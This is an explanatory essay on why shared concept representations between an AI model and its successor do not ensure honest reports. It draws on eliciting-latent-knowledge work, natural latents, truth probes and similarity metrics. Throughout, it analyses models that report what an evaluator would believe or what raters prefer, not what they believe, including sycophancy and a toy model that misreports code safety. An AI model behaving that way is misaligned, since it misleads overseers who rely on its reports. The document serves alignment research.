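# Why shared representations need not make a successor model's reports honest

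## The inference from shared concepts to honest reports

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange concepts in similar ways. It matters for AI safety because developers keep replacing models they have come to understand with successors, newer models that often build on or learn from the earlier ones but are less well understood. Suppose a company's engineers use a language model to judge whether code is safe to run. They trust its answers because they have tested thousands of them against what the code did. The company then trains a successor, which reviews programs too intricate for any engineer to check. Researchers find that concepts such as "password", "encryption key" and "harmless" are arranged in much the same way inside both models. The engineers want to know whether they can trust the successor's answers too.

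If engineers understand the old model and the new one uses the same concepts, researchers can translate the new model's internal states into the old model's terms. The weak step is the further inference that the new model's answers will therefore match what it believes.

### Reading a network's internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output by computing successive layers of numbers, called activations. A large language model has thousands of activations per layer, and researchers treat each layer's list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. This pattern of activations is the network's representation of the input.

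Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point in the same direction. It is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

To see what it means for two models to agree, suppose a model with only two activations represents "password" as (1, 0) and "encryption key" as (0.8, 0.6). A second model represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). In each model, the cosine similarity between the two concepts is 0.8. The similarity between "password" in one model and "password" in the other is 0, but rotating the first model's vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise gives exactly the second model's vectors. The models share concept geometry, meaning how the representations of different concepts lie relative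 to one another. The rotation is a translation, meaning a mapping that takes a representation in one model to the representation with the same content in another.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a single property from a model's activations. Researchers collect labelled inputs, such as statements marked true or false, and fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights define a direction in activation space. If true and false statements separate along it, researchers call it a truth direction and the classifier a truth probe. Probes can also test whether two models store something in a similar way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), for instance, fits a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model answers correctly, then applies it to a second model's activations to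 predict whether the second model does. A run with shuffled labels shows the result expected by chance.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a truth probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, it ranks the true statement higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

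In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and it acquires much of what it represents about the world this way. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good replies and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which strengthens whatever produces answers that raters score highly.

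### Two hypotheses about shared concepts

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners know objects only by their shadows. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either come to represent the world that produced them. Huh and colleagues compare networks by relative structure, as in the toy case. They take the inner products between each network's representations of the same inputs and measure how well the two networks' inner products match.

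Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, every additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so a model that must do many things has fewer options left. Second, larger models can search a wider range of solutions and are more likely to find the best one, if there is a single best one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple fits, which makes a big model less likely to use its spare capacity on an unusual representation. They also acknowledge limits to the argument. Two models can't converge if their data carry different information, and a system built for one narrow task may rely on shortcuts that other models don't share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is among the papers that dispute how far real networks have converged.

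Convergence appeals to people hoping to read AI systems because it would make it easier to translate between models' representations. Huh and colleagues argue that if two representations are aligned, a simple function should map one to the other. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) includes this in the hypothesis itself, stating it as convergence on one representation "up to some transform". Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, is slow and expensive, and it would be far more useful if findings carried over from one model to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says this depends on how deep the similarity goes. Models might share only their recurring patterns of computation, or they might also share the internal encodings, in which case detailed methods would transfer more readily.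 *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) takes a strong form of the optimistic view, treating a tool built on one model as an estimate of a mechanism that other models share.

The natural abstraction hypothesis reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. John Wentworth, the independent researcher who developed it, stated it in three parts in an interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022). He said that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many different kinds of mind will converge, that these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance. A water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, but someone across the room needs only about six numbers to describe its position, and nearly all the other detail has no effect on them. Wentworth also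 points to babies, who learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Learning it by brute force, from all the ways of sorting images into apples and non-apples, would take something like 2 to the power of a million examples, so babies must already have a narrow idea of what counts as a concept. If neural networks narrow the possibilities in the same way, people should be able to find familiar concepts inside them.

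*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out the mathematics behind the idea. It describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Each agent's latent must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the latent, learning X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. The bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. Alice's latent may also satisfy a second condition, redundancy, which means that you can work out the latent from either observation alone. For example, you can work out a bicycle's colour from any small patch of it in a photograph. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one, since you can work it out from any large chunk of the gas, and the chunks are independent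 once you know the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Anything that can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is information the two share. Bob's latent must contain all the shared information, so it determines Alice's. Without redundancy, the guarantee fails, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. The result is also robust to small errors in the conditions.

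If the older code reviewer takes Alice's role and the successor takes Bob's, then wherever the theorem's conditions hold, the older model's natural concepts are functions of whatever the successor uses in their place. This guarantees that the concepts can be translated, but only for observations that the two models predict alike, and a more capable successor will predict many things differently. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the function.

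*Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a research proposal on an effective altruism forum, goes further. It argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds in practice, translating between a model's concepts and human ones would be less difficult, which would avoid the hard case of eliciting latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. But translation is only one part of that problem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) assume from the outset that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and they still find that much of the problem remains.

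### Honest reports and truthful reports

The remaining question concerns honesty, which is easy to confuse with truthfulness. A report is honest if it states what the model believes, even when that belief is false, whereas a truthful report only has to be correct. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, describes an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids stating falsehoods.

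Friedl and colleagues formally define an honest answer as the one most probable by the system's own model of the world. They illustrate honesty without truthfulness with a football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly tell him a player is offside and he believes them, his offside call is honest but false. The referee would be truthful without being honest if he privately thought the linesmen were mistaken but called offside anyway to please the home crowd, and the player really was offside. *Representation Engineering* (2023) requires a truthful model's assertions to be correct, whether or not the model believes them.

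The same combinations arise for the code reviewer. Suppose a program really does contain a dangerous flaw:

| The model believes | The model answers | Honest? | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | yes | yes |
| unsafe | safe | no | no |
| safe | safe | yes | no |
| safe | unsafe | no | yes |

An engineer who runs the program learns whether the model's answer was right, but not whether the model believed it. This is true of the older model as well. Engineers trust it because of its record of correct verdicts, which is evidence of truthfulness on code they could test. The record is also some evidence of honesty, since a model that is nearly always right about such code is probably saying what it believes there. But the worry is about code that nobody can test. So even a perfect translation into the older model's terms would give people no more assurance about the successor than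 they had about the older model.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many published evaluations claiming to measure honesty actually measure accuracy. They distinguish between a model's statement, its belief and the ground truth. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models may output fewer falsehoods if they are converging on an accurate picture of reality and their training data are rich enough. That would bring the models' beliefs closer to the truth, but it would not by itself reduce any gap between their beliefs and their statements.

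Some philosophers and AI researchers want a stricter definition of honesty than the one in *Truthful AI*. Evans and colleagues had worried that a system could satisfy that definition through strategic delusion, by coming to believe convenient falsehoods and then sincerely stating them. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) attributes this problem to the thin definition, which it calls overly simplistic, and offers a more demanding one. The thin definition is still a useful test here, because an argument that cannot show that a model meets it cannot show that the model meets a stricter one.

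### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument for trusting the successor has five steps:

1. The two models share concepts.
2. A translation exists between their representations.
3. Some identifiable state in the successor is its belief.
4. The successor's reports follow that state.
5. They still follow it after further training.

Convergence bears directly on only the first two of the five steps. The conclusion requires all five, so strong support for the first two is not enough. If steps 1 and 2 are certain and each of the other three has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.51. Further measurements of similarity will not raise that probability unless they also bear on steps 3 to 5. The following sections test each step against the evidence.

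Step 3 requires a belief state, which is the internal state, if there is one, that the model relies on as its estimate of how things are. Shared concepts don't show which state that is. While reading a program, the successor may represent its own estimate that the code is unsafe, the programmer's evident confidence that it is fine, and the verdict an engineer would probably give. All three could have exact counterparts in the older model and translate without loss. Researchers can find a candidate by translating the older model's truth direction into the successor and seeing what it picks out there, but they must then show that the successor relies on that candidate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true, if anything, the concept of honesty is "operationally undefined". Ren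 and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining belief through behaviour, as the answer a model gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This definition makes lying measurable but leaves open which internal state, if any, produces the answer.

Step 4 concerns the model's reporting disposition, its tendency across situations to base its reports on its belief state. Knowing which concepts a model has does not tell us whether it has this disposition, even when the concepts are about honesty. A person, for example, needs the concept of a lie both to tell one and to refrain from telling one. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) examines whether independently trained models organise information about their own behaviour in compatible ways. If they do, a detector built on the older model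 might recognise deception in the successor. That would be valuable, but it would not make the successor any less inclined to deceive.

Step 5 is included because developers usually post-train a model again to fix complaints, add skills or suit a new product, and they may use it to help train the next model. Checks on one version may not hold for later ones, because another round of training could leave every concept's representation unchanged but change which internal state drives the answer. For example, the code reviewer might still represent a flaw exactly as before but learn to give the verdict its raters prefer. A comparison of concept geometry would not reveal that change.

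## Formal arguments that the same representations allow different reports

Two models can have the same concept geometry and still answer differently. Suppose models A and B review code, and each has two activations. For any program, let t be +1 if the code is safe and −1 if it is unsafe. Let e be +1 if the engineer who evaluates the answers would conclude that the code is safe, and −1 if she would conclude that it is unsafe. Both models always compute t and e correctly. A's state is (t, e), and B's state is (−e, t), which is A's state rotated 90 degrees counterclockwise. A reports t and B reports e, so their answers differ whenever the engineer's conclusion would be wrong.

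| Code | Engineer's conclusion | A's state | B's state | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | safe | safe |
| safe | unsafe | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | safe | unsafe |
| unsafe | safe | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | unsafe | safe |
| unsafe | unsafe | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | unsafe | unsafe |

Rotation preserves every distance and angle, so a similarity measure based on inner products gives the two representations a perfect score, and each can be translated exactly into the other.

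The training programs are simple enough for the engineer to judge correctly. On these, t equals e, and both models score 100%. They then review 100 harder programs, 20 of which fool the engineer. A gets all 100 right and B gets 80. A truth probe for A has the weights (1, 0). Rotating the weights along with the states gives (0, 1), which picks out B's second activation, and that is t. The translated probe is therefore right about all 100 programs, including the 20 that B misreports. (The example stipulates that t is what both models believe. In a real model that would need its own test, and carrying a probe across is messier.)

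Researchers also need some of the hard programs to find the right translation. On the training programs, each model has only two states, and A's (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correspond to B's (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The rotation and a reflection that flips the sign of the first activation both fit these pairs. Under the reflection, A's truth probe becomes (−1, 0), which reads e in B. The translated probe would then agree with B's report on every program, and researchers who fitted the reflection could wrongly conclude that B was honest.

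### How training leaves the choice open

A's and B's reports depend on different variables, and training on the same data can produce either model. Let a model's report be r = w₁t + w₂e, where a positive value means "safe", and let the training loss be (r − t)². On the training programs, e = t and t² = 1, so the loss simplifies to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step against the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Here both derivatives equal 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so both weights change by the same amount at each step. Their sum approaches 1, while their difference, w₁ − w₂, never changes. The table shows two runs that start with differences of +0.4 and −0.4, with a step size of 0.1.

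| Step | Weights, first run | Weights, second run | Loss in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, 0.2) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.52) | 0.13 |
| limit | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 |

When a program fools the engineer, e = −t and the report becomes (w₁ − w₂)t. The model from the first run then reports 0.4t, which has the right sign, while the model from the second reports −0.4t, which has the sign of the engineer's mistaken verdict. The two runs have the same loss at every step, so the engineer could not tell from the training curves which model she was getting.

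A few hard programs in the training data would determine whether the model learns to report t or e. If their labels are correct, they add a term proportional to (w₁ − w₂ − 1)² to the loss, so the difference w₁ − w₂ moves to +1 and the model ends up reporting t alone. If the labels record the engineer's mistakes, the added term is proportional to (w₁ − w₂ + 1)², so the difference moves to −1 and the model ends up reporting e alone. When one training program in a hundred fools the engineer, the difference moves about a hundredth as fast as the sum, but it still reaches the same value with enough training.

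### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the general version of this problem. Its example is an AI system that runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show for a proposed sequence of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the video right, so in some sense it knows about the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They can train the reporter only on scenarios that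 people understand.

Christiano and colleagues analyse what such training might produce by treating both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. Two different reporters then fit the training data perfectly. The direct translator converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own variables into values for the human's variables. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a person. In the toy example, A is a direct translator and B is an evaluation simulator.

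The two reporters have equal loss if all the labels are correct. If people mislabel some scenarios, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

In the toy example both reporters are equally simple, since each reads off one number. In the SmartVault their complexity can differ greatly, and the direct translator's complexity depends on how well the predictor's concepts match human ones. A person might think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, a short translator can search the points for the diamond and check which description applies. But if the predictor represented the world as physical fields, the translator would have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules and then to solid objects before it could say how many people are in the room. The translator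 gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, with no obvious limit. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model of the world, so it is the simpler of the two if the predictor's concepts are alien enough.

### Why shared concepts might favour honesty

Convergence could make honest reports more likely, as well as making translation easier. If a successor's concepts are close to ours, or to those of an older model we understand, the direct translator stays short. The human simulator would still have to specify all the human's concepts, how they relate and how to reason with them. A training process that tends to find simple solutions should then find the direct translator.

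*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence for such a tendency from experiments in which neural networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. It also cites Burns and colleagues (2023), who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models corrected some of the errors, and did better still after unsupervised training related to the task. Harris and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can correct errors in its feedback if its existing concepts make the intended answer the simpler fit.

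Concept geometry can be some evidence about a model's reports, provided that researchers know which concept the model represents more strongly. In a modified version of the toy example, the model represents the truth twice as strongly as the engineer's conclusion, so its state is (2t, e), and both weights start at zero. The derivative for each weight is proportional to the size of its activation, so the weight on the truth grows twice as fast, and it also multiplies an activation twice as large. Training ends with the report 0.8t + 0.2e. When the engineer is wrong, this equals 0.6t, which has the right sign even though no training label separated t from e. A successor with the same geometry and the same starting weights would also end up honest. If the state is instead (t, 2e), the same calculation gives −0.6t, which has the wrong sign.

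A serious gap in the simplicity argument, though, is its assumption that the reporter would have to build its simulation of the human from scratch. After pretraining, a language model may already represent what an engineer would conclude about a piece of code, and reporting that conclusion could be as simple as reporting the truth. Shared concepts would then simplify both the honest reporter and the one that simulates the human, and honesty could lose its advantage. Some errors are also simple to describe. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which is easy to learn and scores well whenever raters reward agreement.

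Even a complete match between a model's concepts and ours might not make eliciting latent knowledge much easier. Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain" whether mismatched concepts accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### What the natural latents theorem guarantees

The simplicity argument also depends on the two models sharing the concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees this only for natural latents, and only if the models agree about the pair of observations behind the latent. They can disagree about everything else.

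Small failures of mediation and redundancy add only limited uncertainty to the translation. If the successor's variable leaves some dependence between the observations unexplained, and you can only approximately recover the older model's variable from each observation, the uncertainty in the translation is at most the first error plus twice the second. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. You can nearly always tell from the second batch which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The bias fully explains the dependence between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two sides were equally likely.

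Natural latents do not always exist, but searching for them in data may be practical. The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests looking for three variables, each of which explains the dependence between the other two. A new proof of the result in the title appeared in August 2026.

The theorem does not ensure honesty, because the truth and the evaluator's opinion can both be natural latents. If a program corrupts its data on every run, you can tell from either of two test runs that it is faulty, and the fault explains why the runs agree. If two engineers with the same training review the program, you can tell from either review what engineers of that kind conclude, and their shared way of judging explains why the reviews agree. The theorem guarantees a translation for both concepts but has no bearing on which one the model reports.

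The guarantee that the two models' concepts match may also fail where the engineers most need it. If a flaw appears only on one rare input, you can't detect it from either of two ordinary test runs, so it is not a natural latent of those runs. Nothing then guarantees that the older model's concept of the flaw has a counterpart in the successor.

### An impossibility result with a shared vocabulary

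In Friedl and colleagues' work, the agent and its developers share variables that give them a better common vocabulary than any similarity measurement could establish. Each question is also unambiguously about one of these variables.

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are facts about the environment, the agent's decisions and the score the agent is trained to maximise. The agent gives an answer D about a fact Y, and scores 1 point if D matches E, the evaluator's best guess at Y, and 0 otherwise. If the developers cannot observe Y, the score cannot depend on it directly. In one example, the developers of a weather reporter have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine against the truth.

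In symbols, an answer y is honest if the agent's own probabilities satisfy this condition for every alternative ŷ:

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

Theorem 4.1 shows that if the agent's observations are enough to determine the true answer, then above some level of capability its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who reward truth would then also reward honesty. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct causal model of it. The correct model gives the true answer a probability of 1, so a close enough approximation gives it more than one half. The theorem applies to almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and answering does not change that state.

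Under Theorem 5.1, if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in that training is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes are learnable when the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. For example, an engineer who always approves code from a particular library makes learnable mistakes. This is the toy case in which wrong labels drive the difference between the weights to −1. If she instead mislabeled a random 5% of programs, her mistakes would not be learnable, because the best prediction of her verdict would still be the truth.

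In Theorem 5.2, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may then produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere. In training, matching the evaluator gives the same answers as reporting the most probable answer, so the evaluation simulator also performs optimally and an indifferent strategy may select it.

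Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. Given this definition, they mainly need to prove that an evaluation simulator is always among the candidates. The theorem does not give the probability that the strategy will output one. A strategy that produced honest models 99 times in 100 would still count as indifferent if its developers could not rule out the remaining case.

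The paper's abstract states the result for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, which is broader than the proof supports. In the toy example with the state (2t, e) and zero starting weights, the feedback depends only on behaviour, yet gradient descent always produces a model that gives the true verdict. Developers who knew the geometry and the starting weights could rule out the simulator. The theorem still matters to developers of real models because they do not currently have that knowledge.

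Incentives can make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, bidders do best by bidding what they think the object is worth. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. A deployed model, however, usually gets no reward for an individual answer, so its honesty depends on the disposition it acquired in training.

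### Better-informed labels

One possible remedy is to train on cases where the truth and the evaluator's opinion differ. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then label what happened. If the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities, she might exploit number 9 while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer would get this case wrong, but one that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100 would get it right. The second reporter would still fail on an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

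*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same idea to training an honest persona, which is meant to reveal information a model has. If someone who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, simulating that person is the easiest strategy to learn. The method therefore has another model write the data and tells it which of two responses came from a prompt for bias. This removes the advantage of simulating an outside reviewer, but the trained model could still simulate the better-informed labeller, and would then repeat the labeller's mistakes.

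Harris and colleagues tried telling the model how reliable its feedback was. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The model earned 1 point for correctly rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one. A label in the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the label described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level of suggestibility that never appeared in training. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels.

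This is encouraging, but the training data contained information that distinguished truth from approval. Whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, rejecting it earned more. Even so, the method worked in only six of nine runs. In the other three, the model stayed sycophantic, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

### Choosing models by their internals

If both reporters can behave well in training, developers can instead look at how a model produces its answers. Christiano and colleagues examine several penalties based on this. One penalises computation, since a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred, while a simulator must reason through the human's whole model. The penalty fails if that reasoning takes little computation compared with finding the relevant information in a very large predictor.

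Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. In the counterexample, a robber rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Early in its computation, the predictor can already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it has not yet computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter trained to answer early can therefore say "safe" based on what people will believe, without waiting for the prediction of whether the diamond is stolen.

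A different proposal penalises reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so it works with almost any predictor, whereas a direct translator depends on the details of a particular predictor. The penalty would be less effective at separating the two if models converged, because a direct translator would also work with many predictors if they encoded the same concepts in the same way.

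Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible predictor that defeated it. Their counterexamples don't show that the strategies would usually fail. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

Developers could also select models directly, which in the toy example would mean inspecting the weights and keeping only runs in which w₁ is greater than w₂. Theorem 5.2 does not apply to this strategy, because it is no longer indifferent between the two kinds of model. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work. Convergence is most useful here, because a truth probe translated from the older model could supply the candidate for t. Researchers would still have to test the candidate and measure how much the report depends on it.

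A result in logic also raises an objection to any method that identifies a model's concepts by fitting them to a teacher's answers. To interpret the predictor, a reporter has to match words such as "diamond" to things inside it. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and a large network contains a great many states that could serve as one. A reporter could therefore match "diamond" to whatever makes the teacher's answers come out true, and then translate accurately on that basis. The teacher's feedback would not correct this, because it does not show what the predictor's states represent.

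More data rules out interpretations that fit by luck. If a network has a million yes-or-no features unrelated to the question, about 1,000 will match all of the teacher's first ten answers by chance, and almost certainly none will match her first 40. But a feature that represents the teacher's own opinion will match every answer she gives.

Requiring the interpretation to preserve the older model's concept geometry would exclude many more interpretations, but not always enough. The four possible states of model A are the corners of a square, and swapping t and e maps the square onto itself, so the geometry fits either reading equally well. Researchers could tell the readings apart with one program that fools the engineer, as long as they know whether the program is really safe. Real models have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to be so symmetrical, but researchers would still need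 cases like this to check that they had found the truth and not the evaluator's opinion.

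## Measurements of how similar separately trained models are

In the toy example, model B's states are clearly a rotation of model A's. Real models are too large to compare by eye, so researchers run the same inputs through both models and summarise the agreement as a single score. Most of the evidence for and against convergence comes from two such scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the inputs overall, while mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs each model places closest together.

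### How the two scores work

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks. Researchers record each model's activations on the same n inputs in a table, X for one model and Y for the other, with a row for each input and a column for each activation. They subtract each column's average. Within each model, they then take the inner product between the representations of every two inputs, which gives one long list of numbers per model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two lists. The most common version, linear CKA, has a compact formula:

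CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score is 1 if the two lists are proportional, and 0 if no activation in one model correlates with any activation in the other.

Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each input i, researchers find its k nearest inputs in each model, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and work out what fraction of them the two models share:

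mKNN(X, Y) = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose models C and D have one activation each, in which case CKA is just the squared correlation between the two activations. They process six programs, two of each kind:

| | Password programs | Payment programs | Image programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| Model D | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

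In both models, each program's nearest neighbour is the other program of its kind, so mKNN with k = 1 is a perfect 1. But the models order the three kinds differently, and CKA is only 0.25.

Suppose model C places four harmless programs at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and four dangerous ones at 100, 101, 103 and 104. Model D uses the same positions but swaps the middle two programs in each group. Every program has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, so mKNN is 0. But CKA is 0.999, because the wide gap between the groups outweighs the differences within them.

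CKA stays the same if you rotate or reflect a representation, or scale all of it by one factor, but it changes if you stretch a single direction. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these properties, partly because networks trained from different starting weights tend to agree on the directions in which their activations vary most. CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks where earlier measures failed, but directions with little variation hardly affect the score. The mKNN score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are, or on how anything beyond them is arranged.

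CKA can also be fragile. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving a single input in one of two identical representations brought CKA almost to zero, though the classes in the data remained just as easy to separate.

### What converges as models grow

Both scores are above zero even for unrelated models. With k = 10 and the 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used, two unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours by chance. For CKA, the chance level depends on each model's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the expected score when the inputs of one model are randomly shuffled:

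chance CKA = √(d_X · d_Y) / (n − 1)

where d_X and d_Y are the effective dimensions. If both are 500 and there are 1,024 inputs, unrelated representations score about 0.49.

Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their CKA can rise without any real convergence. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so extra layers make a high score more likely by chance.

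*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both effects. The method shuffles one model's inputs, so that pictures are paired with unrelated captions, and repeats the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, the score that only 5% of them exceed becomes the new zero. If that score is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

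The paper applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while mKNN's stayed near 0.85. The paper concludes that models converge on local neighbourhoods, with little evidence that their global layouts converge. As Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Huh and colleagues had themselves reported only "a very weak trend" with CKA, so the CKA result is less of a reversal than it may seem.

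Bangachev and colleagues also offer an explanation for why neighbourhoods might match across networks even when the global layout does not. In their statistical model, each object has a few attributes, and a network represents the object as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute. Two objects that share many attributes are close together in any good network. The weights and the exact angles between directions depend on the architecture and training, so distances can differ between networks.

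Comparing CKA with mKNN changes two things at once, because CKA is global and depends on distances, while mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are nearest neighbors. To separate the two, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a global score that does not depend on exact distances. For each model, all n inputs are connected in a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the least total length. The score is the number of links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also survived calibration, generally rose with model size, and closely tracked mKNN (a rank correlation of 0.968).

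They then required the distances to match as well. After rescaling, each shared link counted for less the more its length differed between the models. With a tolerant setting, where a twofold difference halves a link's weight, the neighbour score fell to 85.6% of its original value and the tree score to 83.0%. With a strict setting, where a 1% difference cuts the weight to about 0.37, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. Part of this drop is automatic, since a stricter requirement can only lower the score. The upward trend with model size also faded, which is more informative. On this evidence, larger models are increasingly similar in which inputs they group together, but much less so in the exact distances between those inputs.

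Shi and colleagues question how much the tree score adds. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score.

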